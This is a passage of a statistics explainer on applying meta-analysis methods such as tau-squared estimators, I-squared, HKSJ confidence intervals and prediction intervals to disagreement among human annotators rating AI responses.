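For plain averages, annotators whose few ratings happen to be close together get too much weight. If each annotator gives $m$ normally distributed ratings and the analyst estimates every $v_j$ separately, the weight $1/v_j$ is too large by an average factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$. This factor is 1.12 with 20 ratings each and 3 with four, and with three or fewer the weight has no finite average. This inflates Q, and the excess looks like real differences between annotators.

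Bakbergenuly and colleagues measured this effect in simulations of differences between two plain means, with 5, 10 or 30 studies and as few as 12 participants per study. DerSimonian-Laird, REML and Paule-Mandel all overestimated $\tau^2$ when it was zero or small and studies had 40 or fewer participants, though Paule-Mandel was generally the least biased. In the most extreme setting, with five studies of 20 participants, the estimates averaged between 1.6 and 1.8 when the true $\tau^2$ was zero. All three methods were acceptable when studies had at least 100 participants.

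Their corrected version of DerSimonian-Laird uses a larger expected value for Q. In a form that fits one average per annotator, with no real differences, the correction is

$$E[Q] \approx (n-1) + 2\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{p_j^2}{m_j - 1}, \qquad p_j = 1 - \frac{w_j}{\sum w_i}$$

For five annotators with equal weights and four ratings each, every $p_j$ is 0.8 and the expected value rises from 4 to about 6.1. If the analyst in the example had estimated each $v_j$ separately, the corrected estimate would be (12.5 − 6.13)/0.04, or about 159, instead of 212.5. In the simulations, the corrected estimator was the least biased overall and was practically unbiased when both groups in each study had the same variance.

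Developers can often avoid the problem by pooling the noise variance over all the annotators. Errors in the noise estimate then average out before truncation and add little imprecision. With five annotators, four ratings each and $\tau^2$ equal to $v$, estimating the pooled noise raises the standard deviation of the $\tau^2$ estimate only from $1.41v$ to $1.46v$. With two ratings each, it rises to $1.55v$. The number of annotators therefore matters much more than the precision of the noise estimate.

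The estimators behave differently with standardised scores, which some researchers calculate by dividing a difference in means by the standard deviation within the study, to combine results measured on different scales. A developer might do something similar for annotators who use different parts of a rating scale. Extreme standardised scores have larger estimated variances, which reduces their weight. In a companion simulation, Bakbergenuly and colleagues found that all the estimators were slightly too high when $\tau^2$ was zero, but DerSimonian-Laird fell further below the true value as $\tau^2$ grew, and was still too low with 250 participants per study. Paule-Mandel stayed close to the true value throughout, and REML was somewhat too low in small studies.

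Votes on the log-odds scale have the same problem, and van Aert and colleagues show that it can make the Q-profile interval unreliable too. They simulated 160 trials with 30 patients per group, a 10% outcome rate among the controls and a true $\tau$ of 0.5. The nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 22% of the time. When they replaced the estimated sampling variances with the true ones, coverage rose to 92%, so errors in the variances caused most of the shortfall.

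With only five such trials, the interval was wide enough that it usually contained the true value despite the bias. As the number of trials grew, the interval narrowed around the wrong value. Plain means can have a similar problem in the opposite direction. In some settings with 30 studies of 20 participants, Bakbergenuly and colleagues found that standard intervals missed a true $\tau^2$ of zero in about a quarter to a third of cases. A developer who responds to a wide interval by hiring hundreds of annotators should therefore also replace the standard two-step calculation, for example with a model of the raw votes.

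The estimated average can be wrong for the same reason. Lin (2018), in *Bias caused by sampling error in meta-analysis with small sample sizes*, simulated studies with 5 to 10 participants and a true log odds ratio of 1.5. The pooled estimate was 0.30 too low on average, whether there were 5 studies or 50. With 5 studies, the 95% confidence interval was wide enough to contain the true value 98% of the time, but with 50 it did so only 83% of the time. Plain mean differences had almost no such bias. If a developer scores votes as log-odds, this bias would make a popular response look closer to a tie than it is.

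### Can subgroups make up for missing annotators?

Huang, Röver and Friede (2026), in *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies*, propose using the subgroup results that trials often report, such as separate results for men and women. Splitting each of $k$ studies in two gives $2k$ results, from which they calculate Q and a DerSimonian-Laird estimate. Before truncation, the estimate has an average of

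$$E[\hat{\tau}^2_{\text{sub}}] = A\tau^2 + B$$

The factor $A$ is less than 1 because the two halves of a study share its true effect, so they resemble each other more than results from different studies do. With equal studies and equal halves, $A$ is 0.67 for two studies, 0.80 for three and 0.89 for five. The term $B$ is positive if the treatment works better in one subgroup than in the other, and zero if it works equally well in both.

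Huang and colleagues divide the estimate by $A$ and then use the larger of the result and the ordinary DerSimonian-Laird estimate. They also choose the split with the largest difference within each study, so one study might be split by sex and another by age. These choices tend to make the estimate too high. They accept this because they want a reliable confidence interval for the average effect, and too low an estimate of $\tau^2$ would make that interval too narrow.

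The method was tested in 10,125 scenarios with two, three or five studies. With two studies, the subgroup estimates were zero at most about half as often as the standard ones, and taking the larger estimate reduced the number of zeros further. The standard estimators underestimated $\tau$ by more as the true differences grew. Truncation biases estimates of $\tau^2$ upward, but estimates of $\tau$ can still be too low on average. For example, if the estimated variance is zero half the time and twice the true variance the other half, its average is correct but the average of its square root is 29% too low.

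For moderate to large $\tau$, the new confidence intervals for the average effect were much shorter than the usual intervals for small samples, and they still contained the true effect more than 95% of the time. The advantage shrank as the number of studies increased. In a real set of six trials of a class of diabetes drugs, the standard estimators gave a $\tau$ of zero and the subgroup method gave about 0.10. The upper confidence limit for the hazard ratio rose from 0.925 to 0.976, close to 1, which would mean no effect.

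A single annotator can't be split into men and women, so a developer would have to split each person's ratings instead. Splitting them into two random halves gives no new information about differences between people, because any gap between the halves is judgement noise, but it gives the method another chance to produce a positive estimate. With three annotators who don't differ, known noise and one random split, taking the larger of the two estimates reduces the share of zero estimates from 63% to 47%, and the additional positive estimates are all false signs of disagreement.

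If the developer split the ratings by session, or by which response appeared on the left, the gap between the halves would include changes of mood or a habit of favouring one side of the screen. Choosing the split with the largest gap for each annotator would add as much of this inconsistency as possible to $\tau^2$. Overestimating $\tau^2$ in this way is sensible when the developer wants a cautious interval for the average rating, but it is a serious fault when the developer is deciding whether to pay for personalisation, because inconsistency within each person would look like a difference in taste.

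The method fits better when countries take the place of studies. A developer with votes from only three countries could split each country's voters by age or sex and use the subgroup results to get a cautious estimate of the variance between countries. As with any comparison between countries, one vote per person would be enough, but it wouldn't show how much individuals differ.

A developer can often recruit more annotators, whereas a medical reviewer with three trials usually can't get more. If $\tau^2$ equals $v$ and the noise is known, going from five annotators to twenty reduces the chance of a zero estimate from 26% to about 4%, and the standard deviation of the estimate from $1.41v$ to $0.65v$. Collecting that many repeated judgements on every item would be expensive, so a developer might do it only for a sample of contested items.

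## What does I-squared measure, and when does it mislead?

I-squared is the estimated share of the spread in annotators' average answers that comes from real differences between annotators rather than from judgement noise. Because it is a share of the observed spread, it rises when annotators answer more often, even if nobody's preferences change. It doesn't measure how far apart annotators' positions are, and with three to ten annotators it is biased and very imprecise.

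The usual formula is

$$I^2 = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{n-1}{Q}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of annotators. In the example with five annotators whose averages are 10, 20, 25, 40 and 55, Q was 12.5, so I-squared is 1 − 4/12.5 = 68%.

If every annotator has the same within-annotator variance $v$, I-squared estimates

$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}$$

I-squared targets $\rho$ because substituting the average value of Q, $(n-1)(1 + \tau^2/v)$, into the first formula gives $\rho$. The estimates from the example give the same figure, since 212.5/(212.5 + 100) is also 68%.

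Higgins and Thompson introduced I-squared in 2002, in *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis*. They wanted a measure that didn't depend on the number of studies or the units of the results. Q grows as studies are added, and the between-study variance $\tau^2$ depends on the units. Rescaling ratings from a −100 to 100 scale to a −1 to 1 scale, for example, divides $\tau^2$ by 10,000. I-squared stays the same under rescaling, and the quantity it estimates doesn't depend on the number of studies.

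When annotators have different sampling variances, the analyst has to choose a "typical" $v$ and an estimator for $\tau^2$, and these choices can change $I^2$ a lot. *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* tries various combinations on the thirteen BCG vaccine trials and gets $I^2$ values from 47.4% to 94.2%. The usual formula gives 92.1%.

When annotators give different numbers of ratings, I-squared under the usual formula also depends on who gave the most. In the earlier variation where the five annotators gave two to eight ratings each, I-squared is 47% if the annotator at 25 gave eight and 75% if the annotator at 55 did.

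### A reliability coefficient for annotators

The target has the same form as an intraclass correlation coefficient, which measures how reliable a test or a group of raters is. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, defines this coefficient as the variance between subjects divided by the total variance. The "I" in I-squared originally stood for "intraclass", though *Reflections* now prefers "inconsistency".

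A reliability coefficient depends on how many measurements go into each average. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated AI-generated text, and the reliability was 0.116 for one annotator's ratings but 0.282 for the average of all three. Both figures describe the same data. If $R$ is the reliability of one measurement, the reliability of an average of $m$ measurements is

$$R_m = \frac{mR}{1 + (m-1)R}$$

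With $R = 0.116$ and $m = 3$, this gives 0.282.

In that study the texts were the subjects and the annotators were the measuring instruments, so differences between annotators lowered the reliability. The annotators' mean ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, which suggests that they used the scale quite differently. For I-squared on a single item, the annotators are the subjects and each person's repeated ratings are the measurements, so differences between annotators raise the coefficient. A high I-squared therefore means that the same people would probably disagree in much the same way if they judged the item again, and a developer would be wrong to read it as a sign of good agreement.

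### More repeats raise I-squared

I-squared approaches 100% as studies become more precise, for the same reason that a reliability coefficient approaches 1 as more measurements are taken per subject. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, using 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. They simulated versions of the trials with 4, 16 and 64 times the precision, as if the number of patients in each trial had been multiplied by the same factor. They kept the true $\tau^2$ at 0.018, the estimate from the real trials.

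| Size of each trial | Estimated $\tau^2$ | Q | I-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.018 | 85 | 18.6% |
| 4 times | 0.008 | 98 | 29.2% |
| 16 times | 0.027 | 454 | 84.8% |
| 64 times | 0.028 | 1,708 | 96.0% |

Rücker and colleagues drew new results for each trial size instead of reusing the old ones, because a larger trial's result would tend to be closer to its true effect. Each simulated row is a single random draw, so the estimates of $\tau^2$ vary around 0.018. The target $I^2$ values for the three simulated rows are about 48%, 79% and 94%. The first simulated row fell well short of its target because its estimate of $\tau^2$ happened to be low.

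The same pattern appeared in real data. Among 99 published meta-analyses with some estimated heterogeneity, I-squared was higher when the typical study was larger, even after adjustment for $\tau$.

For annotators, the number of repeats takes the place of the number of patients. In the example, a single rating has a noise variance of 400. Suppose the true $\tau^2$ is 212.5:

| Ratings per annotator | Within-annotator variance, $v$ | $\tau$ | Target of I-squared |
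|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 14.6 points | 35% |
| 4 | 100 | 14.6 points | 68% |
| 16 | 25 | 14.6 points | 89% |
| 100 | 4 | 14.6 points | 98% |

Nobody's preferences differ between the rows. The first row assumes that the developer knows the noise variance from elsewhere.

This can create a false pattern if a developer collects more repeat ratings for items that look contested. With two ratings per annotator on ordinary items and eight on contested ones, the targets for $I^2$ are 52% and 81%, even if $\tau^2$ is 212.5 for every item. The contested items would seem to involve more real disagreement only because each annotator rated them more times.

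I-squared also tends to rise when each annotator votes more times, even if their preferences stay the same. Suppose annotators repeat their own answer 80% of the time and agree with each other 65% of the time. Real differences between them then account for about 43% of the disagreement between single votes. If each annotator votes four times and the analyst compares their vote shares, the value that I-squared estimates is 75%. With twenty votes each, it is 94%. All three percentages are correct, but the first is a share of the variance of single votes and the other two are shares of the variance of averages.

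Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *An alternative measure for quantifying the heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, propose always using the variance of single observations:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one observation within a study, or of one rating from the same annotator. The paper gives an example of three populations with means of −0.05, 0 and 0.05 and standard deviations of 1, which overlap almost completely. The quantity that I-squared estimates is 50% with 400 people per study and 90.9% with 4,000, whereas the paper's measure is about 0.25% in both cases.

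In the rating example, their measure would be 35% no matter how many times each annotator rated the item. For votes, it is the share of the disagreement that is real, which a developer can calculate from the two agreement rates. *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis* extends the measure to log odds ratios, where a $\tau^2$ of 0.3 corresponds to about 8% and 3 to about 48%.

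Yang and colleagues call this an absolute measure because it doesn't depend on sample size, but it is still a ratio. If clearer instructions halved the noise variance of a single rating from 400 to 200, the measure would rise from 35% to 52% even though the differences between people hadn't changed. It is therefore a good measure of how much of the disagreement between single answers is real, but not of how far apart people are.

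### The same percentage can hide small or large differences

*Basics of meta-analysis* (Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hypothetical treatment with an average effect of 50 points and an I-squared of 50%. Its effect in different populations could range from 40 to 60 or from 10 to 90, because an I-squared of 50% is consistent with either range. A doctor might recommend the treatment everywhere in the first case but hesitate in the second.

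The next table shows three items with an average position of 30 on the scale from −100 (B far better) to 100 (A far better). The target of I-squared is 68% for all three. The last two columns assume that true positions are normally distributed.

| Standard error of an annotator's average | $\tau$ | Middle 95% of true positions | People who prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2.9 points | 24 to 36 | Almost none |
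| 10 points | 14.6 points | 1 to 59 | 2% |
| 20 points | 29.2 points | −27 to 87 | 15% |

On the first item, nearly everyone has the same mild preference for A. On the third, roughly one person in seven prefers B, and a developer might want to know who they are. I-squared is the same because the sampling noise grows in proportion to the real differences.

Ranking items by I-squared can put an item on which people differ less above one on which they differ more. If $\tau$ is 2.9 points for one item and each average has a standard error of 1 point, the value that I-squared estimates is 89%. If $\tau$ is 14.6 points for another item and the standard error is 20 points, that value is only 35%, although people's positions are five times as far apart.

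I-squared also ignores where the overall average lies. Subtracting 30 from each of the five annotators' averages in the example gives −20, −10, −5, 10 and 25. All five annotators preferred A before, but now three prefer B and two prefer A. Q, I-squared and $\tau$ don't change. To find out whether people disagree about which response is better, a developer needs the overall average as well as the spread around it.

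Borenstein and colleagues recommend reporting the range of effects directly, which analysts usually do with a prediction interval. A report should at least include $\tau$, but *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* found that only 26% of meta-analyses gave $\tau$ or $\tau^2$.

### How biased is it with few annotators?

With five annotators and equal, known $v$, the average value of I-squared has a simple formula. If true positions and errors are both normal, $(1-\rho)Q$ follows a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. Averaging I-squared over that distribution, and counting every negative value as zero, gives

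$$E[I^2] = e^{-2(1-\rho)}$$

The average is therefore 0.14 when annotators don't differ at all, 0.37 when the true share is 0.5 and 0.67 when it is 0.8. The same calculation for other panel sizes gives:

| True share, $\rho$ | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 7 annotators | 10 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

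Truncation makes the top row too high, as it does for $\tau^2$. The other rows are too low because Q is in the denominator. With five annotators and a true share of 0.8, Q averages 20, which gives an I-squared of 80%. A Q of 10 gives 60%, but a Q of 30 gives only 87%, so panels that happen to agree closely lower the average by more than unusually divided panels raise it. The two biases roughly cancel when the true share is about 0.2.

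The standard reference on this bias is von Hippel (2015), *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*. It correctly reports an average I-squared of 0.12 for seven studies with no real differences. An earlier version, von Hippel (2014), *Estimates of heterogeneity (I2) can be biased in small meta-analyses*, gives 0.135 for five studies, which agrees with the formula above.

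But the 2015 paper also reports that with seven studies and a true share of 0.8, I-squared averages just 0.52. This figure is in the abstract, and it conflicts with the paper's own equation for the bias before truncation:

$$\frac{2\rho - 2}{df - 2}$$

where $df$ is the number of studies minus one. For seven studies and a true share of 0.8, the bias is −0.4/4 = −0.10, so the average before truncation is 0.70. Replacing negative values with zero can only raise it. For seven studies, direct integration gives

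$$E[I^2] = e^{-3(1-\rho)}\left(1 + 1.5(1-\rho)\right)$$

which is 0.71 when $\rho$ is 0.8. The bias is therefore about 9 percentage points, not 28. The same formula gives 0.52 when $\rho$ is 0.64, which is 0.8 squared, so the error may come from squaring the true share by mistake. No correction seems to have appeared.

The paper also calls the bias undefined for three studies, but this is true only before truncation, when a Q close to zero can make the statistic hugely negative. After truncation, I-squared always lies between 0 and 1, so it must have an average. When there are no real differences, the paper's formula becomes 0/0 with three studies, but integrating directly gives a bias of 0.15.

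Imprecision is a bigger problem than bias. The Q-profile interval for $\tau^2$ in the example ran from about 12 to 2,480. Dividing each limit by the sum of that limit and 100 gives an interval for I-squared of 11% to 96%. Von Hippel recommends reporting such an interval alongside the estimate or instead of it. He cites a finding that typical intervals in the Cochrane Library run from zero to about 60%.

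All of these calculations treat the noise variance as known. If the analyst estimates each annotator's variance separately from four normally distributed ratings, Q averages about 7.5 instead of 4 for five annotators who don't differ. A Q of 7.5 gives an I-squared of about 47%. The approximate correction from Bakbergenuly and colleagues gives an average Q of 6.1, which is too low with so few ratings. Pooling the noise variance over all the annotators avoids most of this error.

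### Why fixed cut-offs don't work

Many researchers sort I-squared into categories. In 2003, Higgins, Thompson and two colleagues tentatively described values of 25%, 50% and 75% as low, moderate and high. The Cochrane handbook gives a rough guide for randomised trials, with ranges that overlap:

| I-squared | Suggested reading |
|---|---|
| 0% to 40% | Might not be important |
| 30% to 60% | May be moderate |
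| 50% to 90% | May be substantial |
| 75% to 100% | Considerable |

The handbook warns that thresholds can mislead, and that how much an I-squared value matters depends on the size and direction of the effects and on the strength of the evidence. Yet Rücker and colleagues cite reviewers who concluded that they must not combine studies when I-squared was above 50%. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* finds no theoretical justification for such a fixed threshold. *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I2 in Meta‐Analysis* (2026) argues that the handbook's ranges overlap, which alone makes them unsuitable as decision rules.

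In the rating example, raising the number of ratings per annotator from 1 to 100 moves the target from the border of the first two categories to "considerable". A developer could therefore choose the category by setting how many times each annotator rates.

Even with a fixed number of repeats, five annotators are too few to place an item in the right category reliably. The next table shows how often I-squared would fall into each band if the noise were known:

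| True share | Below 25% | 25% to 50% | 50% to 75% | Above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 16% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 38% | 21% | 31% | 9% |
| 80% | 10% | 9% | 28% | 52% |

If the true share is 50%, the most likely result is an I-squared below 25%. A developer who flagged every item with an I-squared above 50% as a real difference in preference would miss about 59% of items with a true share of 50% and flag about 9% of items where people don't differ. In a dataset of 10,000 items with no real differences, that is about 900 false alarms.

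One example in the Cochrane handbook has only two trials, one favouring the treatment and the other showing harm. Its I-squared is 75.2%, which falls in both of the top two categories. The handbook notes that two studies give poor estimates of both heterogeneity and inconsistency.

Rücker and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold for $\tau$ in advance, based on how much variation would matter in practice. A reviewer might decide that odds ratios of 0.8, 1 and 1.25 are too different to combine, which corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.22 on the log scale. A developer could do the same with ratings. Suppose the average position is 30 and the developer wants to act if more than 5% of people prefer B. If positions are normally distributed, the threshold is 30/1.645, or about 18 points. The estimate of $\tau$ from five annotators would still be very imprecise, but the threshold would be based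 on something the developer cares about.

### Why proportions give such high values

The usual categories are particularly unhelpful when each study reports a proportion, such as the share of people with a disease. *Meta‐analysis of prevalence* (2022) looked at 134 meta-analyses of this kind and found a median I-squared of 96.9%. The middle half ran from 90.5% to 98.7%, so nearly all would count as "considerable". I-squared was higher when the pooled proportion was below 10% or above 90%, and when the meta-analysis included more studies.

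Large samples are a major reason I-squared can be high even when the true values differ little. If surveys of 10,000 people find a disease in about 10% of them, each result has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If the true rates vary with a standard deviation of only 2 points, the value I-squared estimates is 98%.

A developer comparing groups of annotators would encounter this. In the earlier example, 100 people in each of four countries voted on one item, and 50%, 55%, 65% and 70% chose A. I-squared is 72%. If the true variance between countries equaled the estimated variance, the value that I-squared estimates would be about 96% with 1,000 voters per country and 99.6% with 10,000.

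The 96% refers only to the spread of the four national shares, and means that very little of that spread is sampling error. It does not mean that 96% of the disagreement is due to nationality, since differences between countries account for only 2.5% of the variance of a single vote. Even if the countries' true shares differed with a standard deviation of just one percentage point, the value I-squared estimates would be about 81% with 10,000 voters per country.

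Individual annotators who vote only a few times have the opposite problem, because their vote shares are very noisy. With so few votes, the choice of scale has a large effect on I-squared. Suppose again that half the population choose A 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, and that everyone votes four times. On the probability scale, $\tau^2$ is 0.04 and the average noise variance of a vote share is 0.0425, so the target for I-squared is 48%. On the log-odds scale with half-vote corrections, I-squared would be zero in a large sample, just as the estimate of $\tau^2$ was.

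### When a relative measure is useful

Higgins and Thompson didn't intend I-squared to be independent of precision. As Rücker and colleagues point out, the original paper explains that sets of studies with the same $\tau^2$ but different sampling errors will give different values of I-squared, and it recommends $\tau^2$ for describing how much the true effects differ. *Reflections* defends I-squared as a measure of whether results are inconsistent with one another given their sampling errors.

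Rücker and colleagues contrast I-squared with R-squared in regression, which converges to a true value as the sample grows, whereas I-squared approaches 100% as studies get larger. They concede that the two are more alike if sample size is counted in studies and new studies are about as large as the old ones. In medicine, the second condition often fails because large trials tend to follow small ones. But a developer can give every annotator the same number of repeats on every item. The value that I-squared estimates then stays fixed as annotators are added, and differences in I-squared between items reflect differences in the ratio of $\tau^2$ to noise. Because I-squared has no units, it can also be compared between items rated from 1 to 7 and items rated from −100 to 100.

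The target also shows how much to trust an individual annotator's average. If positions and errors are normal, the best estimate of annotator $j$'s true position is

$$\mu + \rho\,(y_j - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average position of all annotators. In the example, the annotator with an average of 55 is 25 points above the mean, and 68% of 25 is 17, so the estimate is 47. With only one rating per person the same annotator's estimate would be about 39, and with 100 it would be almost 55. Here the dependence on precision is exactly what a developer needs, because an average of 100 ratings deserves more trust than a single rating. This would be useful for personalisation, though an estimate of $\rho$ from five people is too uncertain to rely on for one item.

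A developer can also use the target to plan how many ratings to collect from each person. If the noise variance is 400 per rating and $\tau^2$ is 212.5, eight ratings per person are enough to raise the reliability of their averages above 80%.

Hemming and colleagues compared I-squared with a version for raw data from multi-centre trials and found substantial bias in both when there were few studies and little heterogeneity. They still conclude that broad readings of low, medium or high are likely to be valid if researchers remember that the exact value may be far from the truth. That seems too generous for five annotators, because when the true share is 50%, I-squared falls below 25% more than a third of the time. Von Hippel argues more modestly that a biased and imprecise estimate is better than none, and that I-squared depends much less on the number of studies than Q does.

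## When is a prediction interval needed instead of a confidence interval?

A developer who wants to know which response people prefer on average needs a confidence interval, but one who wants to know what the next user would prefer needs a prediction interval, which also allows for the differences between people. In the example with five annotators whose averages are 10, 20, 25, 40 and 55, where positive numbers favour response A, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 52 and the 95% prediction interval from about −16 to 76. So people on average very probably prefer A, but the next person might not.

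If every user will get the same chatbot, the average is a natural guide. It is less useful to a developer who is considering personalisation or worries that some users will strongly dislike a response most people like.

More annotators can offset wider disagreement, so very different populations can give the same average with the same standard error. Higgins and colleagues show this with eight real trials whose results agreed and 80 invented ones whose results were widely scattered. The five annotators' average has a standard error of 7.9 points. Twenty annotators would give the same standard error if the standard deviation of their true positions, $\tau$, were 34 points instead of 14.6. In that population, about 19% of people would prefer B.

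The "next user" in a prediction interval is another person from the same pool as the annotators. If the annotators are paid graduates and the users are teenagers, neither the prediction interval nor the confidence interval accounts for the difference.

### The confidence interval for the average

Both intervals start from $\hat{\mu}$, the weighted mean of the annotators' averages, with weights $w_j = 1/(v_j + \hat{\tau}^2)$ as in the Paule-Mandel method.

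The traditional confidence interval, called the Wald interval, is $\hat{\mu} \pm 1.96\sqrt{1/\sum w_j}$. In the example every weight is 1/312.5, so the standard error is $\sqrt{312.5/5}$, or 7.9, and the interval runs from 14.5 to 45.5.

The multiplier 1.96 would be correct if the developer knew $\tau^2$, but five annotators give only a rough estimate of it. The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman interval, or HKSJ, allows for this. It calculates the standard error from the scatter of the annotators' averages and takes its multiplier from a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom:

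$$\hat{\mu} \pm t_{n-1}\sqrt{\frac{\sum w_j (y_j - \hat{\mu})^2}{(n-1)\sum w_j}}$$

With five annotators the multiplier is 2.78, which gives the interval from 8 to 52.

When all the weights are equal, they cancel, and the formula becomes the ordinary t interval for the mean of five numbers. The within-annotator variance $v$ no longer appears in it. A developer who cares only about the average doesn't need repeated judgements, because the spread of the scores already includes the noise.

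The choice between the Wald and HKSJ intervals matters most for small panels. If real differences are large compared with the noise, the Wald interval contains the true average only about 81% of the time with three annotators, 88% with five and 92% with ten. The HKSJ interval contains it 95% of the time if scores are normally distributed and each annotator's average is equally precise. *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward* (IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm, 2014) describes the method as considerably better than the standard DerSimonian-Laird approach.

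A better estimator of $\tau^2$ doesn't fix the Wald interval's low coverage. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, simulated small meta-analyses and calculated Wald intervals with the DerSimonian-Laird, REML and Paule-Mandel estimators. Coverage was almost the same for all three, and well below 95% when there were few studies. The HKSJ interval's coverage stayed close to 95%, though it was slightly low in some of the smallest meta-analyses.

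HKSJ is less reliable when studies differ greatly in size. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, simulated meta-analyses in which one or two studies were ten times as large as the others. HKSJ's coverage could fall below 95% with as many as 20 studies when real differences made up 30% of the variance, but only with three studies when they made up 90%. A developer can avoid this problem by collecting the same number of ratings from each person.

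The HKSJ interval can also be too narrow when annotators happen to agree closely. Suppose the five averages were 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32, and each still had a standard error of 10 points. HKSJ would give an interval from 28 to 32, although sampling noise alone would give one from about 21 to 39. Veroniki and McKenzie's training slides, *Introduction to new random-effects methods in RevMan* (2024), show a real case from a review of alcohol programmes. The estimated $\tau^2$ was zero, and the HKSJ interval ran from −0.77 to −0.14, while the Wald interval ran from −0.95 to 0.04. Only the HKSJ interval excluded an effect of zero. Röver and colleagues examine a modified version of HKSJ designed to prevent results like this.

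### The prediction interval

The distance between the estimated average and a new person's true position has two sources. The new person differs from the true average, with variance $\tau^2$, and the estimate of the average is itself off by some amount, with variance $SE^2$. These errors are independent, so their variances add up. Higgins and colleagues, whose method is usually called the Higgins-Thompson-Spiegelhalter interval, or HTS, use

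$$\hat{\mu} \pm t_{n-2}\sqrt{\hat{\tau}^2 + SE^2}$$

In the example, the square root is $\sqrt{212.5 + 62.5}$, or 16.6 points. With $n-2 = 3$ degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 3.18 and the interval runs from −23 to 83. Some later versions use $n-1$, which lowers the multiplier to 2.78 and gives an interval from −16 to 76.

No theory settles which convention is right. Higgins and colleagues call $n-2$ a compromise, and *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes it as an ad hoc way to allow for uncertainty in $\tau^2$. The choice matters a lot with three annotators, where the multiplier is 12.7 with $n-2$ and 4.3 with $n-1$. If three annotators had the same spread and noise as the five, using $n-2$ would give an interval from −196 to 256 on a scale that runs from −100 to 100.

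Adding annotators affects the two intervals very differently. The next table holds the mean, the noise and the estimated $\tau$ fixed and uses $n-1$ degrees of freedom for both intervals.

| Annotators | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 to 52 | −16 to 76 |
| 20 | 22 to 38 | −2 to 62 |
| 100 | 26 to 34 | 1 to 59 |
| 1,000 | 29 to 31 | 1 to 59 |

As the developer samples more people, the confidence interval shrinks towards a single point, but the prediction interval shrinks only to about $1.96\tau$ on either side of the average, because people would still differ even if the developer knew the average exactly.

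In medical meta-analyses, the confidence interval often excludes zero while the prediction interval includes it. For the hypothetical blood-pressure trials with scattered results, Riley and colleagues give a confidence interval from −0.48 to −0.18 and a prediction interval from −0.76 to 0.09, so the drug works on average but might do nothing in some settings. For 22 real estimates of how well antidepressants reduce fibromyalgia pain, the prediction interval was −0.83 to −0.02, so Riley and colleagues expect some benefit in at least 95% of settings.

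### Does an interval that crosses zero show that some people prefer B?

A prediction interval that includes zero doesn't show that anyone prefers B. If the mean and $\tau$ were exactly 30 and 14.6, the middle 95% of people would lie between 1 and 59, and about 2% would prefer B. Allowing for uncertainty in the mean widens this range to between −3 and 63, and the t multiplier, which allows for uncertainty in $\tau$, widens it further to between −16 and 76. Most of the extra width therefore comes from not knowing how much people differ.

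With a small panel, the prediction interval often includes zero even when almost nobody prefers B. Suppose the true average is 30, the true $\tau$ is 10 and each annotator's average has a standard error of 10. Only about one person in 740 prefers B, but about 46% of panels of five would give an interval that includes zero, even with the narrower intervals that $n-1$ degrees of freedom give.

The opposite error is rarer. If the true $\tau$ were 30, about 16% of people would prefer B, but roughly one panel in fifteen would still give a prediction interval entirely above zero.

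Kronthaler and Held cite a study of Cochrane meta-analyses whose confidence intervals excluded zero. In about 70% of them, the prediction interval extended to zero or to effects in the opposite direction. Some of those treatments may fail in some settings, but the meta-analyses were also small, which makes the intervals wide.

A developer may prefer to estimate the share of people who favour B. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) calculates such shares from the same t distribution as the prediction interval. For the five annotators, with 4 degrees of freedom, this gives about 7% instead of 2%. The larger figure combines actual differences between people with the developer's uncertainty about the mean and $\tau$, so it isn't evidence of a larger minority.

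Siemens and colleagues test how much their estimated shares depend on $\tau^2$ by repeating the calculation at both ends of its confidence interval. In 22 trials of exercise programmes for heart failure, they estimated that the programmes would be harmful in 2.6% of comparable settings, with estimates of 0.1% and 9.1% at the two ends of the interval. For the five annotators, the same check puts the share who prefer B between 0.3% and 31%. Siemens and colleagues suggest that most meta-analyses need at least ten studies for an acceptable estimate.

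### A person's position or their next answer

The prediction intervals so far are for a new person's true position. A single answer from that person also contains judgement noise, so its prediction interval is wider.

In the example, one rating has a noise variance of 400. Adding this to the 275 under the square root gives a standard deviation of 26 points, and the 95% interval with 4 degrees of freedom runs from −42 to the top of the scale. If a sixth annotator rates the item once and gives −30, that rating is outside the interval for true positions but inside the interval for single ratings, so the developer shouldn't conclude that this person has unusual taste.

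Higgins and colleagues advise predicting a study's true effect in most cases, because a prediction of its reported result depends on how many patients the study has. They see predicting the reported result, which is noisier, as useful mainly for designing a new study. A developer would also need this noisier kind of prediction to compare a forecast with someone's first rating.

One vote per person is enough to estimate the chance that the next vote goes to A, but not to predict the next person's true position, which is 0.6 in the torn population and either 0 or 1 in the split one.

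### How often do prediction intervals work?

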